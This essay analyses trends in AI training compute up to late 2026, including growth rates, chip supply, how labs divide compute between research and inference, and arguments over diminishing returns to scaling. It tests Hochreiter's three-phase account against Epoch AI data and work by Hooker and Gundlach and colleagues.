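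The clearest break therefore came around 2010. Even then, the rate of growth changed without a sudden jump, and dating the change to 2012 instead barely affects the estimates.

The three-phase account has no break around 2010, when training compute began to grow faster. Hochreiter says that the transformer defined the scaling phase, and the transformer dates from 2017. He gives no starting date for the phase, so he could start it in 2010. But that would weaken his second claim, that variety is low during scaling, because Klinger and colleagues found that the diversity of AI research rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated only from 2017. They counted topics, not methods, but their results suggest that AI research was still becoming more varied during the first years of rapid growth in compute.

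### Growth up to late 2026

Some sources give growth per year and others give doubling times. A quantity that grows by a factor of g each year doubles every 12 × ln 2 / ln g months. For 5-fold annual growth, the doubling time is 12 × 0.693 / 1.609, or 5.2 months.

The training compute of frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). In a note of 2 December 2026, Our World in Data, which uses Epoch AI's database, put the growth for all notable models since 2010 at 4.3-fold a year.

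| What grew | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of milestone systems (Sevilla and colleagues) | 1952–2010 | 1.5- to 1.6-fold | 18 to 21 months |
| The same, without the largest systems | 2010–2022 | 4.3-fold | 5.7 months |
| The same, largest systems only | 2015–2022 | 2.3-fold | 10 months |
| Training compute of notable models (Our World in Data) | 2010–2026 | 4.3-fold | 5.7 months |
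| Training compute of frontier language models (Epoch AI) | 2020–2026 | 5-fold | 5.2 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter (Epoch AI) | 2024–2026 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |

The growth rate for notable models is the same as the one Sevilla and colleagues found for the period up to 2022. This match is weaker evidence of steady growth than it looks, because the two periods share twelve years and a recent slowdown would hardly affect the average.

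The highest estimate of training compute in the database is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. That is roughly 3,000 times as much as GPT-3 used in 2020, or 3.6-fold growth a year. This comparison is crude because it depends on how far each model was ahead of its contemporaries, but it suggests that the record grew somewhat more slowly than 5-fold a year.

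According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said GPT-6 Astra was the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs. If 100,000 GPUs each performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the run would take about 109 days. OpenAI already planned to bring 400,000 GPUs online for later work.

The data behind all these trends has large gaps. Epoch AI lists 1,102 notable models, but about half have no compute figure, and many of those are the newest leading models. The seven highest estimates are for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google. None is for an Anthropic model, although Anthropic had more computing capacity than xAI at the end of 2025. The models without figures could have used more compute than the known ones, which would mean growth has been faster than it appears, or some companies could have quietly stopped scaling.

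### Signs of a slowdown

In 2025 there was some evidence that scaling had stopped. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explained that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to scale up post-training, the stage after pretraining, and was under pressure to release a model quickly. The comparison covers only the final training run. GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, because OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The forecast in the title was correct, since GPT-6 Astra now has the highest estimated training compute of any model.

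A shortage of chips also held back larger training runs. An Epoch AI analyst told Transformer that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied about half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months. OpenAI needed those GPUs to serve its customers and run experiments. GPT-6 Astra's training run came close to 10²⁷ FLOP about a year later.

According to Epoch AI, the computing power that chip makers added each quarter grew about 6-fold in 2023 but only about 2.5-fold a year from 2024. The timing of this slowdown fits Hochreiter's account, since he announced the third phase in late 2024. However, 2023 was an exceptional year, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 chips after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Even at the slower rate, chip makers still add about two and a half times as much computing power each quarter as in the same quarter a year earlier.

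Most of that growth comes from higher spending. Each year, a dollar spent on AI chips bought about 1.49 times as much performance as the year before. Dividing 2.5 by 1.49 gives 1.68, so spending on chips must have grown by about 68 per cent a year. If the industry were leaving the scaling phase, one would expect spending to level off.

A real slowdown in training compute may come soon for a different reason. Frontier training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, but Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months don't make sense, because chips and methods improve so quickly that a developer who started later could finish with a better model. Runs should reach this limit around 2027, with a 90 per cent interval of 2025 to 2029. If they then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, annual growth in training compute would fall from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold.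 Developers could make up for this by using more chips at once.

### Where the computing power goes

A shift from building models to using them would be better evidence of an industrial phase than a slowdown would be. Training compute can't show that shift because it leaves out everything that happens after training.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity of five leading developers in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs 1.00 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.62 million. The total was about 6.1 million, and the figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are especially uncertain.

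Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the worldwide total in operation at about 16 million H100-equivalents if new chips take three months to install, or 12 million if they take six. The five developers' share would be 38 per cent in the first case and 51 per cent in the second, and Epoch AI thinks it was probably below half.

Much of the rest went to cloud customers, smaller developers, open-weight models and models for images, biology or robotics. Another large use was recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see online. Meta owned about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, and outside estimates from mid-2025 suggest that its recommender systems used roughly half of that, or about 5 per cent of the world total.

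Recommender systems are evidence against the idea that specialised AI needs little computing power. They do one narrow job in everyday commercial use, as Hochreiter expects of industrial AI, but Instagram's are large transformers.

Within the leading laboratories, computing power has three main uses:

- final training runs, which produce the models that customers use;
- experiments, in which researchers try out methods and train test models;
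- inference for customers.

Research and development (R&D) covers the first two phases, basic research and scaling. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between R&D and inference, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024. Most of the 2024 R&D compute went to experiments rather than final training runs, so a model's published training compute greatly understates the compute used to develop it.

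The growing share of inference is some of the best evidence for Hochreiter's fourth claim, that AI is entering an industrial phase, though much of this inference serves ordinary ChatGPT users rather than industry. The growing share doesn't mean that OpenAI was doing less research and development, because its total capacity grew from about 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later. Half of the 2025 capacity is more than twice what OpenAI had for all purposes in 2024.

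The leading laboratories have been able to grow faster than the chip supply partly because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI gives the example of two companies that together have 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power. If they quadruple their capacity each year while the world total triples, they will have about 40 per cent after two and a half years and more than 80 per cent after five. Their growth would then have to slow to the industry's rate. Continued quadrupling would require the industry to more than double its yearly capital spending, which was already approaching $1 trillion in 2026.

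During such a slowdown, developers would still be scaling as fast as the chip supply allowed, though it might look like the end of Hochreiter's scaling phase.

### Cheaper answers and rising totals

More efficient models reduce total computation only if use grows more slowly than efficiency. Suppose a service answers 1 billion questions a day at 10¹⁵ FLOP each, or 10²⁴ FLOP in all. Engineers then cut the computation per answer 10-fold, to 10¹⁴ FLOP. The service becomes cheap enough for programs to call it automatically, and the number of answers rises 50-fold, to 50 billion a day. The total is now 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day, five times as much as before.

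Something similar seems to have happened to AI as a whole. Roodman found that the cost of reaching a given test score fell about 13-fold a year, yet OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, which suggests efficiency gains were not keeping up with demand.

Hochreiter's industrial examples may be different because each machine needs a limited number of outputs. A controller that updates its forecast every ten seconds makes 8,640 forecasts a day, however little computation each one takes, so a more efficient model reduces the computation for that machine. Total computation across all machines would rise only if companies put controllers on many more machines or replaced simple models with more demanding ones.

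Hochreiter's fifth claim, that industry will favour efficient, specialised models, can therefore be true while AI's total use of computing power keeps rising.

### Hooker's case against scaling

A defender of the three-phase account could accept all these figures and reply that companies are still scaling because they haven't noticed how little they gain from it. Sara Hooker, the computer scientist behind the "hardware lottery", makes the best-known version of this argument. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, asked whether bigger is always better and whether a given amount of compute is a useful threshold for regulating AI. Hooker (2025), in *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, argued that the link between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly, for several reasons:

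- Small models now regularly beat much larger ones. Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with less than a twentieth of the parameters. Two years of submissions to a public leaderboard show the same pattern.
- Much recent progress came from methods that add little training compute, such as distillation, training on human preferences, step-by-step reasoning and letting a model look up documents.
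- Scaling laws reliably predict only how well a model predicts text during pretraining. Performance on actual tasks often improves irregularly, and many of the published laws rely on few data points.
- Future gains will come from computation at the time of use, from synthetic data and from better ways for people to work with AI, more than from adding parameters.

Hooker also blames the belief in scaling for pushing universities out of AI research, concentrating breakthroughs in wealthy regions, and causing companies to stop publishing. This supports Hochreiter's view that scaling narrows a field. But Hooker's preferred future looks more like Sutskever's return to research than an industrial phase. Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* quotes Hooker welcoming the less reliable gains from compute because they make "our purview as computer scientists interesting again".

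The examples of small models compare parameter counts, which are a poor guide to training compute, as Llama 3 8B and GPT-3 showed. But Llama 3 8B, a later and better-trained model than Falcon, did beat it with less training compute. Training Falcon on 3.5 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly five times as much as Llama 3 8B.

This shows that a new method can help more than additional compute, but a developer can also combine the two, as Meta did with its largest Llama 3 model.

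Some of the methods on Hooker's list also require more compute than the list suggests. Distillation does, for example, once the teacher model's compute is counted. Developing and validating new methods can take a lot of compute too. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reports that this has historically been true of the largest algorithmic advances, which developers could not simply find on small models and scale up.

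Progress in 2026 partly supports Hooker's view. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while models without reasoning gained only 6. A new method therefore sped up progress, as Hooker would expect. But reasoning models need more computation for each answer, and the companies that built them then bought more chips than ever.

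### Diminishing returns and "meek models"

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, make a more precise argument. They compare a frontier developer, whose budget grows exponentially, with a "meek" developer who always spends $1,000 on training. Both benefit from better chips and methods. In their formula, the loss depends only on training compute, C:

L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

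The second term is the avoidable loss, which shrinks as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues assume that each year chips deliver 1.4 times as much computation per dollar and better methods make each operation 2.8 times as effective, so the meek developer's effective compute grows about 3.9-fold a year. The frontier developer also increases its spending 3.57-fold each year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold.

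Both start with the same $1,000 budget, which buys about 10²⁰ FLOP. Putting these numbers into the formula gives the following results:

| Years from the start | Frontier spending, as a multiple of meek spending | Avoidable loss, meek | Avoidable loss, frontier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3.3 | 70 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 110 billion | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |

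The frontier developer's lead over the meek developer peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the frontier developer keeps increasing its spending. By then it has removed most of its avoidable loss, so the meek developer has more left to gain. With the smaller exponent that Kaplan's team estimated, the peak would come after about ten years.

The last row is impossible in practice, because the frontier developer would be spending about $110 trillion on training, roughly the output of the world economy. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the gap changes little even if spending growth slows or stops after five years, because returns have already diminished so much by then.

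The gap closes faster for users who only want to run models. Gundlach and colleagues assume that each year a fixed budget can run a model effectively nine times as large, until the user can afford the best model available.

Their real-world evidence is mixed, and they called it inconclusive. On the MMLU-Pro test, the gap between the best model overall and the best one costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens shrank quickly. Among models of a fixed size, with size as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed to stay the same or widen.

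They also pointed out that their formula assumes a fixed body of text to predict, whereas models increasingly learn from reinforcement learning and synthetic data. In a contest, a very small advantage may also be enough to win.

### When the gap does not close

*Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a follow-up by the same group (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), limits the conclusion further. It shows that models trained on small budgets eventually catch up on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test score that cannot exceed 100 per cent. On many measures without a limit, frontier models keep or extend their lead. The same ability can often be measured on either kind of scale.

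For example, suppose a job consists of n steps and a model gets each one wrong with probability ε. If the steps are independent, the longest job it can complete half the time has about 0.69/ε steps. A frontier model that errs on 0.1 per cent of steps can manage about 690 steps, and a cheap model that errs on 1 per cent can manage about 69. If both become ten times as reliable, the difference in their error rates shrinks from 0.9 to 0.09 percentage points, but the difference in job length grows tenfold, because the frontier model can now manage about 6,900 steps and the cheap one about 690.

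Diminishing returns therefore support Hochreiter's argument most for tasks where performance beyond a certain level adds little value. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of chess, in which a cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so a player who only wants a superhuman opponent doesn't need a supercomputer. A fault detector that already catches nearly every fault would likewise gain little from more computing power. Further improvement still matters for an agent that has to run a long project without help, because making fewer mistakes per step allows it to take on longer projects.

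### New evidence from OpenAI

In November 2026, OpenAI published figures that show how its pretraining has progressed. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the loss is the key measure of progress in AI. Pachocki released the results of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of code from OpenAI's software, which the company had kept out of training.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. Raschka (2026) took the figures as confirmation of the title claim, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. They count against the idea that pretraining had stopped producing better models.

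They don't refute diminishing returns, though, because they show the loss over time rather than against compute. In Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the avoidable loss shrinks each year at a rate proportional to the logarithm of the growth in effective compute. For it to shrink seven times as fast, effective compute would have to grow about 78,000-fold (5⁷) a year instead of 5-fold. OpenAI's training runs grew far less than that. If the formula is even roughly right, most of the acceleration must have come from better methods, better data or training data that more closely resembled the test code.

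Better methods would also help small developers if the methods spread. If OpenAI keeps them secret, its lead could last much longer than Gundlach and colleagues predicted. Fogelson and colleagues accept that secrecy would delay convergence, but argue that developers with small budgets would still eventually catch up on measures with an upper limit, as long as some progress is shared.

Revenue shows what the remaining lead is worth to customers, and Fogelson and colleagues consider it an especially important measure. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, as demand for the best models surged, particularly for coding and agent work. Demand for cheaper open-weight models, which were not far behind in quality, may have surged too, but many customers still paid more for the best model, especially for long jobs on which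 a small difference in reliability matters most.
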